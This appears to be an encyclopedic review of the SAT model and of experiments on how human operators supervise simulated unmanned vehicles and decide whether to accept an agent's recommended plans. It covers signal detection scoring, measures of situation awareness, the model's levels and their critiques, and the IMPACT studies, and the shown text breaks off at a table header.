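# Situation-awareness-based agent transparency in human-robot teaming experiments

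## Supervising robots and deciding when to rely on them

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model in 2014. In this literature, an *agent* is a robot or program that perceives a situation and plans, recommends or acts towards a goal. Under the model, an agent should show the person supervising it what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. The *transparency* of an interface is how much of this it shows. Researchers have since tested, with people working mostly with simulated vehicles, whether extra information helps them accept an agent's good advice and reject its bad advice, and how much more effort and time it requires. Most of the agents followed a script with a fixed share of errors, so the results concern human behaviour and do not show what machines can now do.

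### One operator, several vehicles

Under *supervisory control*, a person sets a robot's goals, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong, while the robot steers itself instead of being driven directly with a joystick. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of five supervisor roles: planning the task, instructing the robot, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the outcome. How much the supervisor needs to monitor and intervene depends on how well they planned the task and instructed the robot.

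A widely used scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens grades supervision from level one, where the computer offers no help, to level ten, where it decides everything and ignores the human. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves, and at level six the person has a limited time to veto it. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which people decided whether to reroute a convoy on an agent's advice. It places them at level five, where the person makes a clear *reliance decision* by accepting or rejecting what the agent recommends.

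Armed forces want one operator to supervise many vehicles because operators are scarce and expensive. How many vehicles one operator can handle depends on the work left to the human. In a missile-control simulation by Cummings and Guerlain, which Chen and colleagues review, participants could handle 16 missiles before their performance suffered. Other studies found a lower limit for drones, and the limit generally falls as the vehicles need more manual control.

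Operators can lose track of what their vehicles are doing even well below such limits. Switching between tasks makes people slower and more prone to error, and in one simulated robot game it delayed them by several seconds. People also miss changes that happen in plain view, which is called change blindness. Parasuraman and colleagues asked participants to watch video from an aerial and a ground vehicle, and to report whenever the icon of a target they had already found moved on the map. Participants missed most of these moves, especially when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same time. Professional training doesn't prevent this. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which pilots noticed about 30% of the changes that should have made them revise a flight plan, and another in which pilots noticed one of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of an automated aid.

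Delegating work to a robot makes it harder for operators to stay informed, because they no longer do that work themselves. Human-factors researchers describe such operators as "out of the loop". Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, adds that operators often have trouble working out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. An operator may see that a drone has turned north but not know whether to stop it. Transparency is meant to help operators understand the system's decisions at least as much as to keep them in the loop.

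### Misuse, disuse and complacency

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

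These failures are usually called *misuse*, or overreliance on automation, and *disuse*, the neglect of automation that would have helped, following Parasuraman and Riley (1997). In experiments, researchers define the terms more narrowly so that they can count cases. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), an Australian experiment with a simulated vehicle-management task, misuse means accepting incorrect advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice.

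*Complacency* means checking an agent too little. Wright and colleagues list operator inexperience, high workload and a consistently reliable system as conditions that encourage it. Because reliability has this effect, the more accurate an aid is, the less prepared people are for its rare mistakes. Researchers usually infer complacency from how often people accept wrong advice, as Wright and colleagues did in their convoy-routing experiments. This inference is reasonable but imprecise, because an operator who studied the map carefully and misread it gets the same score as one who never looked.

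The same person may rely on automation too little or too much, depending on how the task is arranged. In experiments that Chen and colleagues summarise, Dzindolet and colleagues gave people an automated aid for spotting targets. When participants had to decide before they saw the aid's answer, they stuck to their own judgement even where it was worse. When the answer appeared together with the scene, they relied on it too much. One explanation is that people were saving effort in both cases, first by not reconsidering a decision they had already made, and then by not forming one from scratch.

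Lee and See define *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, and it also depends on the person's intentions and circumstances. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also like to stay in control. In a study by Beck and colleagues, 84% of participants who knew that a target-detection aid was better than they were still tended not to use it. A display that raises trust ratings therefore may not change what operators do. Lee and See call for *calibration*, a match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, so higher trust is not always better.

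### Scoring a reliance decision

When an agent recommends something and a person accepts or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Hit | Miss (disuse) |
| **Advice is wrong** | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection |

The *hit rate*, H, is the share of correct recommendations that the person accepts. The *correct rejection rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the person rejects, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is one minus that. Neither rate is very informative alone, because accepting every recommendation gives a perfect hit rate and rejecting every one gives a perfect correct rejection rate.

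Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study the perception of faint stimuli, offers a way to separate good judgement from mere willingness to agree. The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves the person with an impression of how sound it looks. Correct advice looks sounder on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, so some bad advice looks better than some good advice. The person accepts whatever clears a certain bar. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and of wrong advice, in standard deviations. *Response bias*, c, is the distance of the bar from the neutral point halfway between them, and it falls below zero when the person leans towards agreement. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

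d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve below it. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84, and z(0.40) is about −0.25.

A hypothetical agent makes 200 recommendations, of which 150 are correct and 50 are wrong. An operator with a sparse display accepts 120 of the correct ones and rejects 30 of the wrong ones. With a richer display, the same operator accepts 135 of the correct ones and still rejects 30 of the wrong ones.

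| | Sparse display | Richer display |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Decisions that were right | 75% | 82.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.51 |

Sensitivity and readiness to agree have both increased. Judgement counts as better even though the operator catches no more errors than before, because greater willingness to agree would, on its own, have let more bad advice through. Had d′ stayed at 1.09 while the hit rate rose to 0.90, the correct rejection rate would have dropped to about 0.43. It stayed at 0.60 because the operator discriminated better between good and bad advice. Even so, the operator acts on 20 pieces of wrong advice with either display, and if those are the dangerous ones, the richer display has not made the operation any safer.

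Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an operator tells good advice from bad. An operator who agrees with all the advice without reading it is right 75% of the time, as often as the operator with the sparse display. Accuracy can also rise through bias alone. When the hit rate reaches 0.90 but d′, which measures the ability to tell good advice from bad, stays at 1.09, about 78% of decisions are right.

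Some bias towards accepting an agent's advice is still sensible. *Signal Detection Theory*, a tutorial, explains that people should set a lower threshold for reporting a signal when it appears on most trials. If an agent is right three times in four and the operator's d′ is 1.09, accuracy is highest at a c of about −1.00. The operator then accepts 94% of the correct advice and about two thirds of the wrong advice, for an accuracy of 79%. This policy is best only if both kinds of error are equally serious. If accepting a bad plan could lose a vehicle and rejecting a good one only wastes a minute, the operator should accept advice much less readily. A negative c therefore does not prove complacency, and whether a shift in c is harmful depends on the stakes, which laboratory tasks seldom reproduce.

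Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of bias only if both sets of impressions are normally distributed with the same spread. Accept-or-reject data cannot confirm this, so the experimenter would need graded ratings of confidence. If the assumption fails, a change in participants' willingness to agree can be mistaken for a change in how well they judge.

Extreme scores also make d′ hard to calculate. For someone who accepts everything, both z values are infinite, and most researchers set d′ to zero. A common workaround replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials of that kind. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* applied this rule to blocks of 100 missions with an agent that was right 75% of the time. In such a block, the rule would give an operator who always agreed a d′ of about 0.42, even though that operator has no sensitivity.

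These studies often set the agent's reliability at around 75%, because an agent at that level is worth consulting but still wrong often enough for experimenters to measure how people handle its errors. Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and found that an aid below about 70% reliability was worse than none.

### Situation awareness

The scores above measure whether a decision was right, but not whether the operator understood the situation. To study that understanding, researchers use the concept of *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in studies of complex systems such as aircraft. She defined three levels, each building on the one before: perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. An operator might notice that a drone's fuel is at 20%, understand that this is too little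 for the flight back, and predict that the drone will come down short of its base. The SAT model borrows this structure, but its Levels 1 to 3 describe the information the agent shows rather than what the operator knows.

In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) treats attention and working memory as critical limits on awareness. This fits what happens when people monitor several vehicles. It also suggests that transparency carries a risk, since each item added to a screen competes for the same attention. Perceiving information also does not ensure that people understand it. Endsley and Kiris found that intermediate automation, compared with high automation, improved people's perception of the situation but not their comprehension of it.

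Researchers disputed the concept of situation awareness early on. In a commentary in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), Charles Billings argued that awareness is an abstraction and so can't be measured. He also thought it circular to say that a pilot erred because he lacked awareness when the error is the evidence that he lacked it. He accepted that investigators could measure what an operator knows about particular features of a situation, which is close to what the better instruments are designed to measure. Others object that perception, comprehension and projection are too entangled to sort into levels.

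*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues had warned in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020) that an earlier synthesis by Endsley overstated this link because it selected results by statistical significance. A transparency study that reports better awareness therefore gives some reason to expect better decisions, but it still has to measure them.

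### How experimenters measure awareness, workload and trust

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews and found 38 different tools for measuring awareness, most with little evidence behind them. The *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT) has the most evidence. The experimenter freezes the task and asks prepared questions that the person answers from memory, such as where the second vehicle is, what it is carrying, and where it will be in five minutes. The experimenter then scores the answers against the truth. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise in which the questions appeared on staff officers' screens twice a day.

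SAGAT is intrusive, and the experimenter has to know in advance what will happen in order to write the questions. It can miss anything the questions leave out. It may also underrate an operator who does not memorise a reading because it is always on the display.

The *Situation Awareness Rating Technique* (SART) is far easier to run, because people rate their own awareness after the trial. But someone who never noticed an approaching vehicle can't know that their awareness was poor, and someone whose mission went well may rate their awareness too highly in hindsight.

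Experiments usually measure *workload*, the mental effort a task demands, with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After the task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. A single rating at the end can miss two minutes of high workload in the middle. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* avoided this problem by asking for a rating from 1 to 10 after every mission, but this interrupted people 200 times.

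Wright and colleagues instead used *eye tracking*, recording how often and how long the eye paused on the screen, as well as the size of the pupil, which tends to widen with mental effort. These data are continuous and don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. But the pupil also reacts to light, and a long look at a panel may mean interest or confusion. Eye tracking mostly measures only the first of Endsley's levels, because a camera can record that a person looked at a warning but not whether they understood it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues undertook their review, *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, because it was unclear which bodily measures predict awareness.

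These instruments can give conflicting results, even for the same person. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles in a simulated space station inspection. On average, awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, as the theory predicts. But for half of the participants, awareness was associated with only one of the two workload measures, either the self-rating or performance on a side task, and for another 30% it was associated with neither. Finding no rise in workload on one questionnaire is therefore only weak evidence that workload did not rise.

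Trust is an attitude, so researchers measure it with a questionnaire. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants rated their agreement with six statements on a five-point scale after each block of 100 missions. One score for 100 missions cannot show whether a person trusted the agent on the right occasions. If a new display raises the average trust rating of an agent that is wrong a quarter of the time, researchers still have to check the hit rate and the correct rejection rate to find out whether the extra trust was deserved.

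## The three-level transparency model

The SAT model first appeared in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), a report for the Army Research Laboratory that contains no experiment. The report reviews research on display design, describes the model, and applies it on paper to two military projects: a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers, and a planning system for mixed groups of unmanned vehicles.

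Chen and colleagues define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Bhaskara defines it as the operator's awareness of these things. The first definition suits experiments better, because the experimenter can set the transparency of a display and then measure the effect on the operator's awareness. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), a design framework that uses the three levels, also treats transparency and awareness as separate. In some branches of engineering, the word means almost the reverse. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that a transparent remote-control system is one so well designed that the user doesn't notice it.

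### Where the model came from

Chen and colleagues took the sequence of perception, comprehension and projection from Endsley, along with the practice of listing what a person needs to know for each. Most of what they listed came from two other sources.

One source of the three-level model was the *beliefs-desires-intentions* (BDI) framework, a way of describing and programming agents that Rao and Georgeff set out in 1995. An agent's beliefs are the information it holds about the world, its desires are the goals it could pursue, and its intentions are the desires it has committed to. A drone might hold the belief that its fuel is at 20%, the desires to finish a search and to get home, and the intention to turn back now. It updates its beliefs from sensors, messages and its own inferences, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. The framework gives interface designers a list of what goes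 on inside the agent that they could show on a screen. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) later built transparency into a programming language for such agents, using the example of a human analyst who needs to know whether a drone has finished surveying an area.

The other source was Lee and See's account, in which trust in automation rests on *purpose*, *process* and *performance*. Purpose covers what the designers built the system to do and whether people are using it that way. Process concerns whether its methods suit the task, and performance covers its reliability, predictability and capability. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator who knows that a vehicle tends to be unreliable on a certain terrain but marks threats accurately. In 2012, Lee proposed that interfaces should show all three, along with their history, in graphics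 simple enough not to overwhelm the operator.

The meaning of "purpose" narrowed in the SAT model to the agent's current goal. An operator could learn from a Level 1 display that a drone is looking for a boat and still not know that its designers never meant it to fly over water.

### What each level contains

*Level 1* is basic information about what the agent is doing. It covers the agent's current goal, intentions, plans, proposed actions, progress, performance and status. For a vehicle, status includes fuel, speed and altitude. One prototype that Chen and colleagues describe shows a plan by drawing a possible route as a dashed line on a map, and the line becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan.

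*Level 2* covers the agent's reasoning. Under it, Chen and colleagues list resource limits, constraints, affordances (features of the situation that help the agent, such as a clear line of sight), feasibility, risk, trade-offs between alternatives, and the history of past performance. Reasons can also be shown graphically. In a design by Kilgore and Voshell, the vehicles that can reach a target soonest have the largest icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can see at a glance why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle.

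*Level 3* is what the agent expects to happen, including predicted consequences, the time a plan will take, and the chance of success with a margin of error. It also includes the agent's limitations, meaning its reliability, its likelihood of error and, again, its history of past performance. The model includes *uncertainty information* (U) at this level, although some experimenters add it as a separate step.

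The following hypothetical recommendation, for a search in fog, grows by one kind of information at a time.

| Information | What the display adds | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Plan A: send Drone 2 to search the harbour. | Is this the area the commander wants searched? |
| Level 2 | Drone 2 has radar that works in fog. Drone 1 is closer but has only a camera. | Is there still fog over the harbour? |
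| Level 3, projection | Drone 2 should arrive in 12 minutes and finish 40 minutes later, with 25% of its fuel left. | Is that soon enough? |
| Level 3, uncertainty | It is uncertain how much the fog will slow the search. The plan assumes normal speed. | Is the fog thick enough to upset this assumption? |

Suppose a patrol has just told the operator that the fog has lifted. Plan A looks sensible on a Level 1 display. A Level 2 display also shows that the agent passed over the closer drone because of the fog, so the operator can see that this reason no longer applies. The Level 3 projection would not expose the mistake, since it may accurately forecast the results of using the wrong drone. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) defend displaying the agent's reasoning with a similar case, in which the operator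 has intelligence that the agent lacks and tells it to ignore one of its constraints.

The last row of the table follows the pattern of an experiment by Stowers and colleagues. According to Bhaskara, each of their uncertainty messages stated what the agent was unsure of and then what it had assumed so that it could still make a plan. In one message, the agent was uncertain how long a search would take and assumed "that the man will be found quickly". The assumption is arguably more useful than the statement of uncertainty, because it gives the operator a definite claim to check.

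### Kinds of information and amounts of information

Chen and colleagues describe the levels of the SAT model as "simply different aspects". Unlike Endsley's levels, these do not build on one another, and an interface may be transparent without all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action, from Level 1, and the projected outcome, from Level 3. In the fog example, this operator would read that Drone 2 is going to the harbour and will be done in 52 minutes, but not about the radar.

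Experimenters have usually stacked the levels. Bhaskara reviewed five early experiments and found that the fuller displays typically kept everything on the sparser ones and added to it. A common sequence is Level 1, then Levels 1+2, then 1+2+3, and in some studies 1+2+3+U. Each step changes the kind of information and increases the amount. If people decide better with 1+2+3 than with 1+2, projections may help on their own, or only when people have also read the agent's reasons. If people decide worse, the projections may have misled them, or they may have had too much to read.

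An experimenter who always shows Level 1 and either includes or omits each of the other two levels has four possible displays: 1, 1+2, 1+3 and 1+2+3. The cumulative sequence omits 1+3, which Chen and colleagues suggest for a hurried operator. Even using all four displays would not completely separate the effects of the kind and amount of information, because the three-level display would still be the longest. To separate them, the experimenter could add more details of speed and altitude to a Level 1 display until it took as long to read as the three-level display.

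The cumulative design has also shaped how others understand the model. Bhaskara relabels the conditions as low, medium, high and very high transparency. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) introduces the SAT model as one of several about the quantity of information. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* recommends Level 1 for familiar tasks, where people can infer an agent's intent by watching it, and "higher" levels for unfamiliar ones. This is plausible, but familiarity with a task may not replace every kind of information equally. For example, an experienced operator may not need an explanation of why radar helps in fog but may still want to know how much fuel the drone will have left.

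### What the model predicts

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues match each level of information to a level of situation awareness. Level 1 should help the operator perceive what the agent is doing, Level 2 should help them comprehend why, and Level 3 should help them project what comes next. The model can therefore be tested fairly precisely. If an experimenter adds the agent's reasons to a display, operators should answer questions about why it acted more accurately, but there is no particular reason to expect improvement on questions about where it is.

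Chen and colleagues expect transparency to make trust better calibrated, not to raise it. Better calibration should then improve reliance decisions, and so performance. In signal-detection terms, the hit rate and the correct rejection rate should both be high, which implies greater sensitivity (d′). The model does not imply that response bias (c) will shift in either direction.

Their classification of reliance decisions adds a fifth outcome to the usual four, in which the operator overrides an agent that is wrong but then makes the wrong correction. In the fog example, the operator might rightly reject Drone 2 but send a drone that is too low on fuel. Experiments that offer only two plans, one of them right, cannot record this outcome, because rejecting the wrong plan means choosing the right one.

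Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues add that transparency can increase trust in a less reliable agent. By showing when it is unsure, the agent gives people grounds to trust its knowledge of its own limits. This seems to conflict with the 2014 claim that people who learn more about an unreliable agent should trust it less. Both claims can be true if they concern trust in different things, since an operator may trust the agent to flag its doubtful plans and therefore distrust the plans it flags.

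The model is much less definite about workload. Chen and colleagues expect workload to increase with the amount of information, because the operator has more to read and process. They also expect Level 3 to offset part of the increase, because the agent calculates the chance of success so that the operator doesn't have to. They do not say which effect should be larger, and they call for experiments to find out. They also do not say how many items a level should contain, or when adding another does more harm than good.

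The model also does not specify a display format. Chen and colleagues suggest some principles from earlier research but concede that the literature is unclear about how best to show uncertainty. They prefer ranges and graphics to bare probabilities, which people often misjudge. For example, a rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, it looks fivefold. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, consider display technique as important as the choice of information. An experiment that finds no benefit from Level 2 may therefore have tested a poor display of that information. For instance, a menu that shows a vehicle's range only while the cursor rests on it forces the operator to remember the figure.

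### Lyons's scheme and the two-way model

In the 2014 model, information flows only from the agent to the person. Joseph Lyons had proposed a broader scheme in 2013, which Bhaskara describes in detail. It distinguishes *robot-to-human* transparency, in which the robot conveys information about itself and its surroundings, from *robot-of-human* transparency, in which it conveys what it has detected about the person.

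Lyons divides robot-to-human transparency into four models. The intentional model covers what the robot is for, and the task model covers its current goals, progress, capabilities and tendency to make errors. The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions, and the environmental model covers how it senses its surroundings and what it has understood about them. The task model corresponds roughly to Level 1 and the analytical model to Level 2. Lyons gives the example of a robot that locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this will know to take over after learning that someone has tampered with the sensors.

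The two schemes differ slightly in what they cover. Lyons's scheme includes the designers' purpose, which the SAT model mostly dropped. The SAT model has a separate level for predicted outcomes, while none of Lyons's four parts is devoted to them.

Robot-of-human transparency, which has no counterpart in the 2014 model, includes a shared understanding of who is responsible for which task and information about the person's state. A robot might detect that its operator is exhausted, say so, and recommend that it take over more of the work. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, warns that people may not welcome such messages. An operator may believe that a little more effort will be enough and conclude that the machine's measurements are wrong. But the same message could explain why the machine has just taken a task away from the operator.

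Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues made three changes to the SAT model in 2018, arguing that agents were turning from tools into teammates.

First, they connected the levels with loops. The choice of plan affects which constraints matter and which outcomes are possible, and a change in the reasoning changes the forecast. Later levels also affect earlier ones. In one example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and then a sign. It meets an obstruction on the way to the tree, so it later picks a route to the sign that avoids the same spot. On this route it gets stuck in mud. Its situation no longer matches its projection, so it adopts the new goal of getting out of the mud, which brings new constraints and a new forecast. A display that was accurate a minute ago may therefore be wrong at all three levels.

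Second, they made transparency two-way. The person can comment on the plan, question the reasoning or correct the forecast, and should also tell the agent their intent and constraints. This is meant to prevent information overload, because people could tell the agent what they need instead of receiving everything. Third, they added information about teamwork, such as each member's role and which tasks they share.

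The experiments in the 2018 paper compare displays that carry information from agent to person, as in the 2014 model, and do not test these additions. The squad robot's display did show what the robot had perceived its human teammates to be doing. The paper calls this an initial step and leaves the test of a two-way version to a future study. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies' review of research needs for the US military, still listed the value of making the human transparent to the machine as a question for research. Rauffet also treats the best combination of robot-to-human and robot-of-human information as an open question.

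Two-way transparency is also harder to test. A scripted agent can display reasons but can't revise them when a participant objects, so the experimenter needs either a working agent or a person who secretly plays its part. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* cites further obstacles, including the difficulty of establishing a natural rhythm in which each side offers and requests information. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* describes a working robot that combines information in both directions and acts on what it receives from the person, but exercising with a robot coach is very different from supervising several vehicles.

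### The same information at different levels

Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, compared four models of what an automated system should disclose, and how and when. A model can guide experiments only if different researchers would apply it in the same way. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, in their report on nuclear power plants, argue that researchers have not applied the SAT model consistently. They found information that belonged to one level appearing at another, or at two levels at once, within the same design. They also found inconsistencies between interfaces from the laboratory that proposed the model.

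Information has not always been assigned to the levels consistently. The 2014 report lists the history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. It treats the age of a weather report as a limitation to show at Level 3, whereas Wright and colleagues' convoy-routing experiments presented the age of a report as additional reasoning, which is Level 2. The squad robot's display showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning even in the sparsest condition, which was nominally Level 1.

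Uncertainty is the most problematic part of the model. The model places it in Level 3, with predictions, but an agent can also be unsure about the present. The squad robot's display, for example, drew a halo around a hazard whose exact location was uncertain. The National Academies' review describes a scheme by Endsley and Jones in which uncertainty arises in the data, in their interpretation, in projections and in the final decision. On that view, U is a property that information at any level can have, rather than a further step. Experiments reflect this confusion by using the label 1+2+3 for different displays. By Bhaskara's account, Mercado and colleagues used it for their fullest display, which added statements of uncertainty to the agent's reasoning, while Stowers and colleagues used it for a display that added projected outcomes and left uncertainty for the next condition.

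Researchers outside the Army programme have defined the levels in still other ways. A model in the workshop proceedings *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018) also builds on Endsley's work, but its Level 0 is the agent's decision without any explanation, Level 1 is the input as the agent perceives it, and Level 2 is the immediate inferences the agent draws from that input.

Skraaning and colleagues conclude that it would be premature to consider the model verified or validated. Verification here means showing that designs express the model consistently, and validation means showing that the model predicts how people perform. Inconsistent designs make validation harder, because if "Level 3" means a forecast in one study and a statement of uncertainty in another, an average of their results does not describe the effect of either.

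Cha, Barnes and Chen had partly tidied the list a year earlier. They placed the history of performance only at Level 3, though purpose now appeared at both Level 1 and Level 2. Some overlap is harmless if, as a defender of the model could argue, the levels classify the use of a fact and not the fact itself. Fuel at 20% is part of the drone's status, a reason for turning back, and the basis of a forecast that it will land with 5%. This argument fits the description of the levels as different aspects of an agent, but it does not give two designers a rule that would lead them to the same display. The label on an experimental condition is therefore a poor guide to what participants saw, and the actual messages matter more.

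### Transparency and explanation

In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley separates transparency from explainability, two things the SAT model combines. Transparency concerns the present and the near future, and it supports situation awareness. Explainability mainly concerns what a system has already done, and it builds the person's *mental model*, their lasting understanding of how the system works. Endsley also divides the awareness that a human-AI team needs into awareness of the task, of the agent, and of the teamwork between them. The 2014 SAT model deals chiefly with the agent, and the 2018 revision added the teamwork.

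The National Academies' review makes the same distinction. Its committee believes that in fast-moving operations people will rely on the live display to make decisions, while explanations will mostly help them on later occasions by improving their mental models. If there is time to read an explanation first, it can influence the decision directly. The review also reports a more sceptical view, that operators in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an agent at all, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in a debriefing.

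Levels 1 and 3 fit Endsley's description of transparency well. Level 2 fits less clearly because it gives the reasons behind a recommendation, which are an explanation even if the agent presents them before the person decides. Her distinction between transparency and explanation offers a rationale for the suggestion that a hurried operator could do without Level 2, since someone who already has a good mental model can often work out the reasons unaided.

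In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, a talk summary, Endsley notes that systems that learn make it harder to maintain both situation awareness and mental models, because what a person knew about the system last month may no longer be true. Participants who work with a scripted agent do not face this difficulty, because its rules stay the same from the training session to the last trial. Experiments with scripted agents may therefore understate how much people need Level 2 information when an agent keeps changing.

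## Experiments on choosing between an agent's plans

In some of the earliest tests of the SAT model, people decided whether to accept or reject an agent's plans. These tests came from IMPACT, a US military project in which an agent helps one operator manage a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. A study of fighter pilots had already suggested that a fuller display would improve decisions but take more time and effort.

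### Fighter pilots and a target classifier

Helldin and colleagues published the pilot study in 2014. They tested an aid that suggests what kind of object a fighter pilot has encountered, and compared three displays. The first gave only text about the object. The second added the aid's suggestion. The third also showed graphics of the sensor values behind the suggestion, along with historical values and their uncertainty.

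Pilots classified the most objects correctly and trusted the aid most with the third display. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that performance and trust improved overall, but decisions were slower and workload was higher. The rise in workload was slight and appeared with the third display. At least part of the delay came from having a suggestion to consider rather than from transparency. Pilots took longer with the second display than with the first, although the second added only the aid's answer and no evidence for it.

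The pilots' average confidence in their decisions did not differ between displays. Their confidence could still have become more accurate, because a pilot who became surer of right answers and less sure of wrong ones might report the same confidence overall. In a questionnaire, the pilots generally expected that longer training with the aid would make their decisions better, more confident and faster. If they were right, some of the delay came from unfamiliarity with the aid, but the experiment was too short to test this.

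Helldin's thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, gives a broader reason to measure such drawbacks. Designers often want semi-automated systems to improve decisions and reduce workload, but several incidents have shown that these systems can require more human involvement and expertise instead.

### The IMPACT task

IMPACT stands for Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, where a UxV is any kind of unmanned vehicle. The US Department of Defense funded the project to study how an operator and several intelligent systems could share decisions while defending a coastal base. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) describe the full system in *Humans and Autonomy*. A mission starts from a "play", a template for a type of task such as route reconnaissance. The agent picks vehicles and sensors for the play and calculates their routes. The operator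 can then adjust the plan or choose another.

The transparency experiments used a simplified version of this task, with a simulated agent and college students as operators. Each participant managed two aerial vehicles, two ground vehicles and two boats. Before a mission, the participant monitored the vehicles' positions and status and received four messages, two of which were relevant to the coming decision. The messages were patrol reports, vehicle updates or notes about the commander's wishes. The mission's objective then appeared, and the agent offered its recommended plan, Plan A, and a back-up, Plan B. The participant weighed the speed, sensor coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each plan and chose one.

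Plan A was the right choice in five of every eight missions. In the other three, Plan B was right, and the agent was mistaken because it did not know something relevant, such as a change in the commander's intent or new intelligence.

Displaying the agent's reasons is particularly useful for catching this kind of mistake, because a participant can see when a recent message has made a reason irrelevant, as in the example of the fog that had lifted. If the agent had instead miscalculated a travel time, its reasons might look as convincing as those for a good plan, and the participant would have to redo the calculation to find the error.

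A participant who chose Plan A every time, without reading anything, would be right in 62.5% of missions, which is a low baseline. The agent's reliability is also below Wickens and Dixon's threshold of about 70% for a worthwhile aid. The IMPACT experiments compared displays with one another and had no condition without an agent, so they cannot show whether participants would have planned better alone.

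### What the displays showed

Two experiments used this task. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) reported the first in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) reported the second in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. They redesigned the interface, moving most of the transparency information from around the map to a separate area below it. Bhaskara gives examples of what participants saw.

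| Information | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A brief instruction, such as a sector search by a friendly boat | Vehicle positions and proposed routes on a map |
| Reasoning | A text box, and a pie chart whose wedges varied in size and colour with factors such as speed and coverage | The weight the agent gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, with text such as a note that one drone is the fastest |
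| Projected outcome | No separate step | How well each plan should do on the same four factors, with text such as a forecast of which vehicle will arrive first |
| Uncertainty | See-through wedges and vehicle icons, with text such as a warning that the effect of fog on speed is uncertain | A statement of what the agent was unsure of and what it had assumed |

Mercado's team labelled its three displays 1, 1+2 and 1+2+3. In practice, the third display mainly added information about uncertainty. The second experiment separated projected outcomes from uncertainty to test which helped.

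### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

In the first experiment, each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each display, and the experimenters varied the order between participants. Performance increased with the level of transparency, as Mercado and colleagues report, but the two kinds of correct decision improved at different levels.

| | Plan only (1) | With reasoning (1+2) | With uncertainty (1+2+3) |
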